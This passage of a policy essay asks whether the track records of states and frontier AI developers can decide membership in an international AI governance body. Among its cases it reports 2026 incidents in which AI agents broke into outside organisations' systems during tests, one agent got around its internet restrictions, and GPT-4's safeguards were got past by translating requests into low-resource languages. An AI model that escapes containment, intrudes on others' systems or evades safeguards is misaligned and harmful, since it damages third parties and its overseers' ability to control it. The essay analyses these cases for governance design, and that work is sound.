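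Simmons and Hopkins paired signatories with non-signatories that had restricted payments equally often over the previous four years and were similar in wealth, trade and many other respects. They could match between 42 and 47 of the 66 signatories. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions, with a 95 per cent range of 4 to 43. Pairing cannot correct for unmeasured causes, but Simmons and Hopkins used membership of the world trade agreement and openness to foreign capital as signs of a government's political will. This answers part of von Stein's worry, but probably not all of it.

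Both sides accept that states that sign tend to differ from those that don't even before signing, so earlier conduct is informative for a membership test. In one of von Stein's models, having restricted payments the year before raised a state's tendency to restrict them again by about five times as much as signing lowered it. Much of this effect is probably inertia, since a government can leave a restriction in place without making a new decision. Approving a dangerous training run requires a new decision each time, so there may be less inertia to make past conduct predictive.

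Von Stein also found that states were less likely to restrict payments in the year they signed than at any other time, and that some restrictions had returned about two years later. An admissions committee that looked only at an applicant's latest conduct would see only its best behavior. The committee should give more weight to what the applicant did before it had anything to gain from a good record.

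### New members of the European Union

Researchers can follow states for many years after they join the European Union. The EU's executive, the European Commission, opens proceedings against governments that break EU law and, if informal talks fail, sends a formal warning called a reasoned opinion. In *Larger and more law abiding?*, Börzel and Sedelmeier (2017) used these warnings to compare each group of new members with existing members. Starting in the second year after entry, they divided the new members' average number of warnings by the older members' median. This ratio allows for the growing number of EU laws and for changes in how strictly the Commission enforces them.

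In three of the four rounds of enlargement, the new members complied better than the older ones. The exception was the 1980s round, when Greece, Spain and Portugal joined. By their sixth year, these three had more than twice as many warnings as the older members.

Each group's performance in its first ten years was a fair guide to its later performance, but the first few years could mislead. The southern members did not fall behind the others until about their fourth year, perhaps because the Commission was lenient with them at first or because they were making a special effort. A body that put new members on probation for two years would have missed the problem.

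*After conditionality*, an earlier article by Sedelmeier, found that virtually all the Central and Eastern European countries that joined the EU in 2004 and 2007 complied with EU law better than virtually all the old members during their first four years. This was surprising because most of the new members were poor and had weak administrations, and the EU could no longer threaten to keep them out once they had joined.

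Applying to the EU may have created the good conduct. *Compliance after Conditionality* (Sedelmeier, 2016) suggests two ways this could have happened. First, to adopt a large body of EU law quickly, candidates set up specialised offices that could do the work even where the rest of the administration was weak. Second, the Commission published yearly reports on each candidate's progress, which led governments to compete and to see compliance as part of being a good member. If this is right, a demanding entry process can make some applicants more reliable, as well as identify those that already are.

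The statistical support for this explanation is mixed. Börzel and Sedelmeier tested the effect of entry conditions in three ways. The effect was clear when they used the number of warnings, depended on the other variables when they compared states with the average of all members, and disappeared when they compared new members with the median of the old ones. Since strict conditions applied only to the later entrants, their effect is also hard to separate from that of anything else those countries had in common.

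The warnings are also an imperfect measure because they cover only the violations that the Commission knows about, and it relies heavily on complaints from citizens and businesses to find them. Some case studies found that some eastern members had passed the required laws but then failed to apply them, especially in social policy. Later comparisons suggest that older members do this about as often in most other fields.

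### Hungary

Hungary joined the EU in 2004 and has received a middling number of warnings for an eastern newcomer. At first its political record looked reassuring too. *Why No Backsliding?*, which combined statistics, expert interviews and opinion surveys, found that political reform in the new member states had at most slowed. It appeared in 2010, the year Viktor Orbán won a two-thirds majority in Hungary's parliament. His government then rewrote the constitution, weakened the courts and put pressure on independent media.

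Many people expected that joining the EU and NATO would help turn the countries in Hungary's region into liberal democracies (Haglund, Schulze and Vangelov, 2022, *Hungary's Slide toward Autocracy*). Hungary instead moved away from liberal democracy while keeping full voting rights in the EU (Stanford's Europe Center, *Guarding Democracy from Within*).

Börzel and Sedelmeier don't think that Hungary contradicts their findings. A government that wants the benefits of membership has good reason to obey ordinary EU law, but it has less reason to respect democratic principles if the penalty for violating them is hard to impose. This is worse for a track-record test than an ordinary failure of prediction, because anyone who watched only Hungary's compliance with ordinary EU law would have seen a respectable record both before and during its move away from democratic principles.

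### Several reputations, and several leaders

Two older theories help explain why Hungary's record misled people. George Downs and Michael Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, argued that a state has several reputations. When a state breaks an agreement, other governments should trust it less mainly on agreements that depend on similar costs and that it values no more than the broken one. If a government stops paying into a fisheries fund during a recession, its partners may reasonably expect it to miss other small payments, but they have little reason to think it would abandon a military alliance.

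A state that has kept many easy promises may still break one that requires a large sacrifice. For example, a state might have an excellent nuclear record because it never wanted a bomb, and that record would be weak evidence of how it would vote on an AI system that could make it rich. Some habits do carry over between fields, though. A government that conceals accidents at its chemical plants will probably conceal accidents in its data centres, because the officials who fear embarrassment are often the same people.

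In the other theory, reputation belongs to the leader rather than the state. Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith (2000), in *Trust and Cooperation through Agent-Specific Punishments*, modelled two states that gain from cooperating but can each gain more for a while by cheating. If one state's leader cheats, the other state refuses to cooperate until that leader leaves office, then resumes with the successor. Citizens therefore have a reason to remove a leader who cheats, which gives leaders who fear removal a reason to be honest. This works best where citizens can replace their leaders easily, so the model implies that democratic leaders' promises deserve more trust.

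In such a system, part of a state's record should expire when its leader leaves. Changes of government seem to affect compliance. Grieco, Gelpi and Warren re-examined compliance with the IMF's Article VIII and found that a shift in the ruling party's orientation to the left or right changed the chance that a country would keep its promise. A committee could give less weight to conduct under earlier governments, but that brings back the problem of short records.

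Judging Hungary by its leader's record wouldn't have helped much. Orbán had already been prime minister from 1998 to 2002, when the country was negotiating its entry to the EU. His conduct changed later, when he had a much larger majority and Hungary was already a member. A record shows how someone behaved under the constraints of the time, and it may be little help in predicting what they will do once those constraints are gone.

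### The promises of frontier developers

Frontier developers have short records, and their technology changes faster than almost any other. A company that has built frontier models since 2023 has a record of roughly three years. Even if nothing terrible has happened in that time, the yearly risk could still be as high as 63 per cent under the earlier formula. The company's latest models can also do things that its first ones could not, so its safe early years are weaker evidence than three safe years at a nuclear plant. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from conduct in smaller matters, starting with whether companies keep their promises.

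Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) carried out the most systematic check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored sixteen companies on what each had publicly disclosed about eight voluntary commitments made from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files needed to copy a model, with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero.

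These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that protects its model weights well but says nothing about it scores zero, the same as one that leaves them exposed, and there are reasonable security grounds for saying little. But for an outside judge, a promise that nobody can check adds almost nothing to a track record.

Companies have also been late in keeping promises that outsiders could easily check. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised that by February 2025 they would publish policies on the most serious risks from their models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had published only a draft by then and missed its own May deadline for finishing it. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025, weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which the company denied.

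Other promises required substantial resources. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The magazine *Fortune* reported the next year, citing people familiar with the matter, that the research team never received close to that amount. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do, one of the most demanding promises in the industry. A new version, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

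Strictly speaking, Anthropic openly changed its promise rather than breaking it. A serious argument for the change is that less careful companies will lead the field if the more careful ones stop on their own. But the pledge was most valuable as evidence of what Anthropic would do when pausing was expensive. If a company can withdraw a promise as competition gets tougher, its years of keeping that promise are weak evidence of how it will behave under pressure. An AI body would have to decide whether to count withdrawn promises as well as broken ones. If it ignored them, companies could keep perfect records by revising their policies before they violated them.

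### The intrusions of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

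At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests it had set up wrongly. The earliest test took place in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September.

Neither company intended what happened, and neither case was a catastrophe, but both are closer to what an AI body would fear than a late safety report is. A company that cannot keep a model inside a test may also be unable to contain a more capable model that could do lasting damage. I expect a few such incidents to predict that kind of failure better than a long list of published policies would.

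The companies' responses are also part of their records. OpenAI let outside organisations investigate, paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until late August. Anthropic stopped some of its security tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. These measures slowed both companies in a close race, so they are better evidence of commitment than a policy document. They did not prevent another failure at OpenAI, where an agent got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September. OpenAI then paused further work on its most capable models and, according to press reports, shelved the planned release of one that had not reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests.

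### Would any developer pass?

An absolute test sets a fixed standard, while a relative test only requires an applicant to be better than the others. Suppose an absolute test required that a developer's models had never entered an outside system without permission, and that the developer had never broken or withdrawn an important safety promise. OpenAI and Anthropic would both fail. If late reports counted as broken promises, xAI would also fail, and Google might.

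Another developer might pass, but perhaps only because it tested its models less thoroughly or did not disclose what it found. Bresk, the fictional state that has disclosed nothing, presents the same difficulty. OpenAI discovered its part in the July attack only after the victim raised the alarm, so even an honest company may not know its own record.

A relative test, which admits the companies with the best records in their group, would always admit someone, although the best of a careless group may still be careless. It would also have to rank companies on very few incidents. Suppose two equally careful and equally open companies have had five incidents between them, each equally likely to have happened at either company. More than a third of the time, one company would have had at least four of the five. A committee that admitted the company with fewer incidents would therefore often be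 rewarding luck.

Drafters could instead set a fixed standard for things that companies can control. They might require a developer to report every intrusion within a set number of days, let outsiders investigate, and stop similar tests until it had fixed the cause. OpenAI and Anthropic have each done some of this, so the standard would not be impossible to meet. It would need to specify whether the reporting period starts when a model breaks in or when the company notices. Anthropic's disclosure came more than three months after the earliest of the tests involved, so it could be late under the first rule but on time under the second. Starting the period when the company notices is fairer to honest developers, but gives developers less reason to look for intrusions.

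## Who judges the record, and can politics be kept out?

If developers must report every intrusion within a set number of days, somebody has to decide whether each report was on time, complete and honest. International bodies have left such judgements to their existing members, to a large voting assembly or to technical assessors. Any of these judges can rely only on what candidates reveal or others find out.

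### Existing members

The political scientist Christina Davis studied the membership rules of more than 300 organisations for *Discriminatory Clubs* (2023). She argues that founders often keep entry criteria vague so that they can admit friends and keep out rivals. In *Members Only*, an interview with Hazel Genieser, she compared these organisations to golf clubs, where members ask who is welcome, rather than soccer teams, which select on performance. A Korean official once told her that when Korea wanted to join the OECD in the 1980s, it was politely told that the club did not accept everyone, but not what it lacked.

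The book's broadest statistical test also appeared as an article, *The forces of attraction* (Davis and Pratt, 2020). Davis and Pratt examined 231 organisations that did economic work between 1949 and 2014, and recorded which of 164 states belonged to each one in each year. They left out organisations that any state could join automatically, and states outside an organisation's region. They chose economic bodies because in a military alliance, security interests and the organisation's purpose are the same.

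The main measure was the share of an organisation's members that had a formal alliance with a given state. When that share rose by one standard deviation, or 27 percentage points, the state's chance of membership rose from 35 to 41 per cent, after allowing for trade, wealth and several other factors. An alliance with the organisation's largest economy raised the chance by 12 percentage points.

Something else might cause both alliances and memberships, so Davis and Pratt also looked at 68 states that had gained or lost at least ten allies in a single year. Over the next five years, these states were more likely to join organisations that included their new allies and less likely to join those that included their former allies.

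The best-known figure from this research is that geopolitics explains 44 per cent of membership decisions. It comes from a model that estimates how well two explanations, one based on alliances and the other on trade, fit each case. Most of these cases are years in which a state stayed in or stayed out, not admissions. Neither explanation includes the state's conduct in the organisation's own field, so the figure doesn't measure how much a good record would have helped. The closest measure of a record in the data is the number of deadly military disputes a state had with existing members, and states with more disputes were no less likely to belong. This fits poorly with the earlier finding that organisations screen out security risks, though it may be because neighbours often fight each other and also belong to the same regional organisations.

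Randall Stone (2023), who reviewed the book, pointed out that researchers usually see when a state joins but not whether it had applied before, so they often can't tell whether a rival is outside because the members rejected it or because it never wanted to join. Stone also suggested that alliances might partly be a proxy for shared ideology or culture. Another reviewer, Tamar Gutner (2024), noted that the theory cannot explain the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China created and Britain, France, Germany and India helped to found.

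Politics and conduct are also hard to separate. Negotiations on China's entry to the world trade system stopped after the Tiananmen massacre, and the OECD suspended Russia's membership talks after Russia invaded Ukraine. Davis and Pratt treat these as cases of states excluding rivals, but a supporter of track-record tests could call them responses to terrible conduct. Even so, members may punish a rival for an offence they would overlook in an ally.

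Alliances mattered less in organisations where a new member needed a supermajority, unanimity or a committee's approval, probably because one powerful sponsor cannot bring in an ally alone. But such rules can also let one opponent keep an applicant out, as India's experience with the Nuclear Suppliers Group suggests. Alliances mattered most in security organisations and least in environmental ones. Governments see advanced AI as a source of military power, so even if a body that approves AI training runs formally resembled an environmental regulator, they would probably choose its members more as they choose military partners.

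### What the UN Charter lets members consider

A closed list of criteria is one way to restrain members. In 1947 the Soviet Union said it would support Italy and Finland for UN membership only if Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania were admitted too. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether a member could set such a condition.

In *Conditions of Admission of a State to Membership in the United Nations* (1948), the International Court of Justice held, by nine votes to six, that members may not add to the Charter's five conditions for admission. An applicant must be a state, be peace-loving, accept the Charter's obligations, be able to carry them out, and be willing to do so. The Court reasoned that if this list were not exhaustive, members would have an almost unlimited power to invent new conditions. It also held that members must consider each application on its own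 merits, which rules out package deals, where a member votes for one applicant only if others are admitted too.

The opinion still left members much freedom. The Court called the five conditions "very wide and very elastic" and allowed members to consider any political factor they could reasonably and in good faith connect with one of them. A state's past wars, for example, are relevant to whether it is peace-loving. The Court also ruled only on what members say about their votes, since nobody can control their private reasons. A government that wants to block a rival's friend can therefore call the applicant warlike and hide its real motive.

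The opinion was only advisory, and it did not end the bargaining. In December 1948 nine of the Security Council's eleven members voted to admit Ceylon, but the Soviet Union vetoed the application. The deadlock lasted until 1955, when the UN admitted sixteen states at once in the kind of package the Court had rejected.

The conditions are still open to interpretation. When Palestine applied in 2011, members of the Council's admissions committee disagreed about whether it was a state and whether it was peace-loving, given that Hamas controlled Gaza, and they made no recommendation. Ardi Imseis uses the case in *On membership of the United Nations and the State of Palestine* to question the UN's commitment to the rule of law.

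An AI body could go a little further than the Charter by requiring any member that votes against an applicant to publish its reasons and the evidence for them. Governments could still invent respectable reasons, but others could check whether they had applied the same reasons to their allies.

### An elected assembly

A large assembly should be harder for one government to control. The UN tried this when it replaced an older commission with the Human Rights Council in 2006. Critics had complained that governments joined the commission to protect themselves from criticism. All UN members now vote on who joins the council, instead of only 54. Each candidate needs its own majority, and voters are supposed to consider its human rights record.

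In *Did the Creation of the United Nations Human Rights Council Produce a Better "Jury"?*, Adam Chilton and Robert Golan-Vilella (2016) compared members of the Council and of the commission it replaced with other UN states from 1998 to 2013, using scores that combine thirteen sources on repression. On average, commission members scored 0.57 standard deviations worse than other states. Council members still scored 0.37 worse, though the gap was about a third smaller.

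The pattern varied by region. African members of the Council had slightly better records than other African states, while Asian members scored almost a point worse than the rest of their region. The study cannot prove that the new rules caused the improvement, because other things changed between the two periods. An article on the political science site Good Authority concluded that the new process had not improved the Council at all.

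A major weakness is that voters often have no choice, because each region has a fixed number of seats and frequently nominates exactly that many candidates. Chilton and Golan-Vilella found that 21 of the 35 regional elections between 2006 and 2012 were uncontested. In October 2026 all fifteen candidates ran unopposed and won, according to Xinhua's *15 states elected as members of UN Human Rights Council* (2026). One of them was Burundi, which for years had refused to let the Council's investigators into the country.

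Regional groups have reason to avoid contested elections, because rotation gives every country a turn and spares diplomats an expensive campaign against their neighbours. But Human Rights Watch objected in *UN Noncompetitive Elections Weaken Rights Council* (2012) that Africa's rotation system virtually guaranteed seats to countries that did not meet the standards, and that African states with better records were unwilling to challenge it.

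Countries could still reject an unopposed candidate, because every candidate needs 97 votes to win. The campaign group ISHR complained in *HRC results show need for competition in Human Rights Council elections* that nearly every country had instead voted for states that clearly failed the criteria.

Competition helps somewhat. In Chilton and Golan-Vilella's comparisons, the winners of contested elections usually had better records than the losers. Russia lost a contested election in 2023, the year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, though 83 governments still voted for it. Cuba won a seat in the same round, so CIVICUS Lens called competition "no magic bullet" in *Russia kept out of UN Human Rights Council*.

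Records can also matter before anyone votes. Iran withdrew its candidacy in 2010 and Syria withdrew in 2011, after both met strong opposition. These elections look uncontested in the statistics, even though a bad record had kept a candidate out. An AI body that elected its board could encourage such withdrawals by requiring more candidates than seats and publishing an assessment of each candidate several months before the vote.

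### A technical assessor

Few organisations require a standard review of an applicant's compliance, as Davis (2025) notes in *Who Joins the Club?* The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, is an exception. It regularly reviews countries through "mutual evaluations", and an applicant must undergo one before joining. Indonesia did so before becoming the fortieth member in 2023.

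An evaluation takes more than a year. The country first answers a long questionnaire about its laws. A small team of officials from other countries, supported by the task force's staff, then compares the answers with forty recommendations and rates the country on each as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. For example, the team checks whether the law lets investigators find out who really controls a company.

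The team then visits the country for about two weeks to find out whether the laws work. It interviews police, judges, regulators and banks, and reads case files and statistics. It might ask how often detectives requested the name of a company's real owner, how long they waited and whether the answer was right. It uses this evidence to rate the country as high, substantial, moderate or low on eleven outcomes, such as whether criminals lose their money.

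The country and outside reviewers comment on a draft before all the members meet to discuss it. Members can change ratings at the meeting, and they adopt the final report by consensus. Enough bad ratings send a country to a separate review. In the round that began in 2014, low ratings on six of the eleven outcomes were enough. The country then usually had a year to improve before members decided whether to put it on a public "grey list". *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, International Monetary Fund, 2021) estimates that listing reduced the money flowing into a country by 7.6 per cent of its GDP on average.

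Separate ratings for laws and results are useful because governments find it easier to change a law than to enforce it. In 2022 the task force reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 per cent ten years earlier, but that many still struggled to get results. Bresk could pass an excellent law next month on reporting AI accidents, but to do well on a rating for results it would have to show that accidents were being reported.

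Even a rating on the written law can go out of date quickly. The 2016 evaluation rated the United States non-compliant on company ownership. Congress then passed a law requiring companies to name their owners, and in 2024 the task force raised the rating. A year later the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from the requirement.

Critics of the task force object most to the lists. Roughly 200 countries and territories have promised to follow the rules, and all of them can be listed, though most have no vote of their own. Poorer countries have been listed far more often than rich ones. Their controls may be weaker, but they may also lack the staff to prepare for an evaluation or the allies to defend them when members meet. In 2024 the task force agreed to stop reviewing the least developed countries for listing unless they posed a significant risk.

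Pakistan, which was on the Financial Action Task Force's grey list from 2018 to 2022, complained that India was using the process against it. In 2021 India's foreign minister told members of his party that his government's efforts had kept Pakistan on the list. By then Pakistan had completed 26 of the 27 steps in its original action plan. The remaining step, on prosecuting leaders of terrorist groups, was important enough that Pakistan might have stayed on the list without India's efforts. The minister's claim still made it harder to believe that members were deciding on the evidence alone.

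Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday argued in *Can the AML System Be Evaluated Without Better Data?* (2018) that evaluators make little systematic use of data to find out whether anti-money-laundering rules achieve their purpose. If that is right, a country can get good ratings for busy police and frequent inspections while criminals launder as much money as before. Someone assessing a record on AI could make the same mistake by counting safety staff and published policies.

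A technical assessor reduces the role of politics but doesn't remove it, because members still choose the standards, approve the reports and decide on the penalties. But the detailed public reports let others see when members treat two countries with similar ratings differently.

### When honest reporting looks like bad conduct

All these judges face the problem that counting known accidents favours secretive states, even careless ones. Suppose that Aldany has four accidents in a year and publishes them, while Bresk has eight and hides them all. If outsiders discover one hidden accident in five, they will usually learn of only one or two in Bresk. Aldany has half as many accidents and appears to have at least twice as many. (These numbers are invented.)

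Something similar happened in Danish air traffic control. Controllers had filed about 15 incident reports a year, partly because they feared punishment. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that protected people who reported their mistakes, and the number rose to more than 900 in the first year. A committee that judged safety by counting reports would have wrongly concluded that Danish skies had become sixty times as dangerous.

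States can also suffer for being open. In November 2021 South African scientists announced a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron, and within days many governments had banned travellers from the region to protect their own people. South Africa's foreign ministry replied that the bans punished the country for being able to detect new variants quickly.

The incentive is easy to write down. Let r be the damage to a developer's standing when it reports an accident, c the damage when others discover an accident it hid, and q the chance that they discover it. A developer that cares only about its standing will report the accident if

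r < q × c

If outsiders discover one hidden accident in five, the penalty for being caught hiding one must be more than five times the penalty for reporting it. If they discover one in twenty, it must be more than twenty times as large. A body can encourage honesty by reducing the penalty for reporting, raising the penalty for hiding, or improving its chances of discovering hidden accidents.

Aviation reduces r. In 1974 a plane crashed on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier, but the warning had not reached other airlines. The US aviation regulator then set up a reporting system, which many pilots were reluctant to use because the regulator could also punish them. Since 1976 NASA has received the reports instead, and it removes the names before sharing them. A pilot who reports an unintentional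 violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The system doesn't protect people who report crimes or accidents, which other agencies investigate.

NASA has received more than two million reports, so protection persuades people to come forward. It is harder to prove that the reports made flying safer, because aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same period.

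Protected reporting also creates a problem for a membership test, because applicants will stop filing reports if judges can use them, but without the reports judges lose some of the best evidence about an applicant. An AI body could follow aviation by protecting reports of near misses and requiring public reports of serious accidents, such as a model breaking into another company's systems. Keeping the protected reports anonymous would be difficult, though, because so few companies build frontier models that a description of the model might identify its developer.

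Another remedy is to give credit for disclosure. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces or waives part of the fine when a company finds a violation through its own checks, reports it promptly and fixes it. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that facilities that reported their own violations later improved their environmental performance, which suggests that self-reporting can be a sign of real effort. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them. Credit seems to work best when companies think that someone might find the violation anyway. It also needs a limit, or a company could earn it by reporting hundreds of trivial faults.

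The last remedy is to punish only concealment. The International Atomic Energy Agency came close to this in 2004, after South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. The agency's board expressed serious concern but did not report South Korea to the Security Council. It did report Iran in 2006, after Iran had hidden nuclear facilities for years. The contrast fits a rule that punishes concealment, but it may also reflect the much larger size of Iran's programme and South Korea's alliance with the United States. The two cases are therefore weak evidence that lenient treatment persuades other states to confess.

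If only concealment counts against a developer, a reckless one can keep a perfect record by reporting every accident it causes. To prevent this, the body could ignore the first accident with a given cause if the developer reported it on time, but count any later accident with the same cause. Judges would then assess whether the developer learned from its mistakes, which is probably a better guide to how safely it will handle its next training run than the total number of reports. They would still need inspectors, or protection for employees who speak out, to learn about unreported accidents.

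### A proposal for continuous assessment

The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, has proposed regularly evaluating each country's participation in AI governance and linking the results to the country's international reputation. The aim is to deter governments from breaking commitments or arbitrarily withdrawing from them. The proposal appears in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from a programme led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge.

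A score for participation, like the Global Partnership's requirement of a proactive role, would reward activity rather than careful conduct. It could also penalise countries for having been left out. The report cites a UN count of seven prominent AI governance initiatives, in which 118 of the 193 UN members had taken part in none. The report treats this as evidence of exclusion and elsewhere proposes lighter duties for less developed countries. A fair score would therefore have to distinguish governments that refused to take part from those that were not invited.

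The proposal doesn't specify who would assess the record. It mentions two models, the World Trade Organization's trade policy reviews and the IAEA's supervision of compliance. In a trade policy review, WTO staff and the government each write a report and the other members discuss them, but the rules forbid using the review to enforce obligations. IAEA inspectors can enter nuclear sites and check what a government has declared. Only the IAEA model would give an assessor much chance of finding a hidden accident.

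Elsewhere the report favours a platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly. That would give every country a say, but the governments choosing the assessor also vote for unopposed candidates to the Human Rights Council. The UN's scientific panel on AI has suitable experts, but it is not allowed to prescribe policy, and grading governments would come close to doing so. China's new AI organisation could take on the work, but the United States would be unlikely to accept its verdicts, and China would be just as suspicious of an assessor run by the OECD.

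Rival blocs would be more likely to trust a permanent staff drawn from each of them, especially if its findings stood unless a large majority of members voted to overturn them. The World Trade Organization has a stronger version of this rule for trade disputes, in which a ruling takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it. This stopped losing governments from blocking rulings, but the United States obstructed the system another way, by refusing to approve new judges for the appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. An AI body would therefore also need to prevent any single member from blocking the replacement of its assessors.

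## What does it cost to leave actors out, or to let them in?

Even an assessor trusted by every bloc would give some applicants a bad report, and the members would then have to decide whether they are safer keeping those applicants out. Excluding a state takes away its say but not its technology, and admitting it may weaken the rules or make them harder to enforce. How these drawbacks compare depends largely on the danger, but some arguments for inclusion apply regardless.

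### The equality of states

The Charter of the United Nations bases the organisation on the "sovereign equality" of its members. All states have equal legal standing, however rich or powerful they are, and a treaty binds only the states that accept it, so a small group can make rules only for itself. If Aldany and Bresk agree to require licences for dangerous training runs, Cassia can lawfully ignore the requirement, although the other two may refuse to sell it chips until it cooperates.

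States sometimes accept unequal rights. The IMF gives larger economies more votes, and five countries can veto Security Council resolutions. The other members agreed to this when they joined, so sovereign equality doesn't rule out a board with a strict entry test. Sovereign equality is a better objection to a body that puts countries at risk without asking for their consent, as a club of AI producers might do to Dunmere.

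The principle protects states rather than people. Tuvalu has about 10,000 inhabitants and India has more than 1.4 billion, but each has one vote in the General Assembly. A government with a seat may also care little about the citizens a bad decision would harm.

### A say for everyone affected

Many defenders of inclusion therefore start from the people at risk. A maxim of Roman law held that everyone should approve what affects everyone. The modern version is the affected-interests principle, that people affected by a decision should have a part in making it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the basic democratic intuition that people without a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives are likely to be subject to forces they can't control.

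The philosopher Robert Goodin showed in a 2007 article that the principle is hard to apply, because who is affected often depends on what the voters decide. Suppose the AI body has enough inspectors for only one data centre, in either Bresk or Cassia. Inspecting the one in Bresk would make Bresk's neighbours safer, and inspecting the one in Cassia would make Cassia's neighbours safer. If only those whose situation actually changes may vote, nobody can know who is entitled to vote until the vote is over.

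Goodin's solution, as restated in *Democratically Binding* (2011), is to give a vote to everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. Since a government could always spend its money or time on something else, this covers nearly everybody. He accepted in 2007 that the principle would ideally give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He also accepts that such a democracy may be politically impossible, and perhaps undesirable while people have so little sympathy for distant strangers.

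This conclusion is less strange for advanced AI than for most subjects, because an AI system that escaped control could endanger people in every country. The principle therefore supports universal membership even without Goodin's wider reading.

In *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (2015), the philosopher Eerik Lagerspetz sets out several difficulties with the principle. People turned to it to decide where to draw the boundaries of a voting group, but on Goodin's reading there are none to draw. The ideal also doesn't identify the next best arrangement. If all of humanity can't vote on a training run, it doesn't follow that a body of a hundred states is better than a body of ten, because the reasons that rule out a worldwide vote may also count against the hundred.

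Lagerspetz also worries about including too many people. Goodin had argued that voters with nothing at stake do no harm, because they would vote at random and cancel each other out. In Lagerspetz's example, a thousand affected people share a vote with a million unaffected ones. Even if the million vote at random, one side will usually lead among them by several hundred votes. A unanimous thousand would lose about one time in six, and a 600 to 400 majority among the thousand would lose about 42 per cent of the time. Real voters also have prejudices and mistaken ideas about their interests, and governments with no stake in a question can sell their votes or follow an ally.

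The principle also leaves open how much say each person should have. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, argue that a vote should count in proportion to how much the decision affects the voter. They imagine three people and three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to a different person, who supports it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. All three proposals fail if votes are equal but pass if votes are proportional, so that each person gets what matters most to them.

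In a body of governments, proportional votes would give every member a reason to exaggerate its stake. A rival scheme by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca might deal with this better, although Angell and Huseby reject it. It gives everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. Dunmere could save most of its votes for the most dangerous runs, and a government that claimed a stake in every decision would have few votes left for any one of them. Like the hearing about the dam, none of these schemes takes past conduct into account.

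Some theorists prefer to give a say to those who must obey a rule, whether or not it affects them in other ways. This would exclude Dunmere, which has no AI developers for the body to regulate, but admit a reckless developer's government. That result seems perverse for a technology whose accidents cross borders. Goodin's more recent chapter in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (Fung and Gray, 2024) suggests a more practical compromise in which distant people vote only on the kinds of law that systematically affect them. Dunmere could then vote on runs that might endanger it but not on the body's staff salaries.

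People who are not yet born also have a stake in an irreversible decision, and they can't vote. Goodin suggests guardians, like those who act for children, and notes that a guardian must both know the other person's interests and be willing to act on them. Lagerspetz replies that speaking for someone who never authorised it isn't a form of participation. The case for considering past conduct is stronger here than almost anywhere else in the argument, because courts already consider how people have behaved before entrusting them with someone else's interests.

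### What outsiders know

Including more actors can also improve decisions, because the people a technology harms often notice the harm first. On 28 April 1986, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radioactive contamination that had drifted more than a thousand kilometres from Chernobyl. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until that evening. Hugging Face likewise raised the alarm about the July 2026 attack before OpenAI did.

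Countries without an AI industry may know about faults that the developers have missed. In 2023 researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic. They got past GPT-4's safeguards 79 per cent of the time by trying several of these languages. A committee that tested the model only in English could have approved it without noticing this fault.

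The body could collect much of this information through a public reporting channel, without giving outsiders a vote. But outsiders can report a problem only if they know what to look for, and members have less reason to investigate a complaint from someone who can't vote against them. Stix (2021) warns in *Foundations for the Future* that an institution made up mostly of Western members could amplify their concerns and drown out those of other regions. Such an institution could also push countries to join against their own interests, because they fear being left out of a growing network.

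### Why some bodies start small

The strongest reasons to restrict membership concern enforcement. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) defines an enforcement problem as the strength of each member's incentive to cheat. Members may have no incentive to cheat on an agreement about technical standards, because a state that departs from the common standard mostly hurts itself, but they have a strong incentive to cheat on an agreement to delay a profitable AI model.

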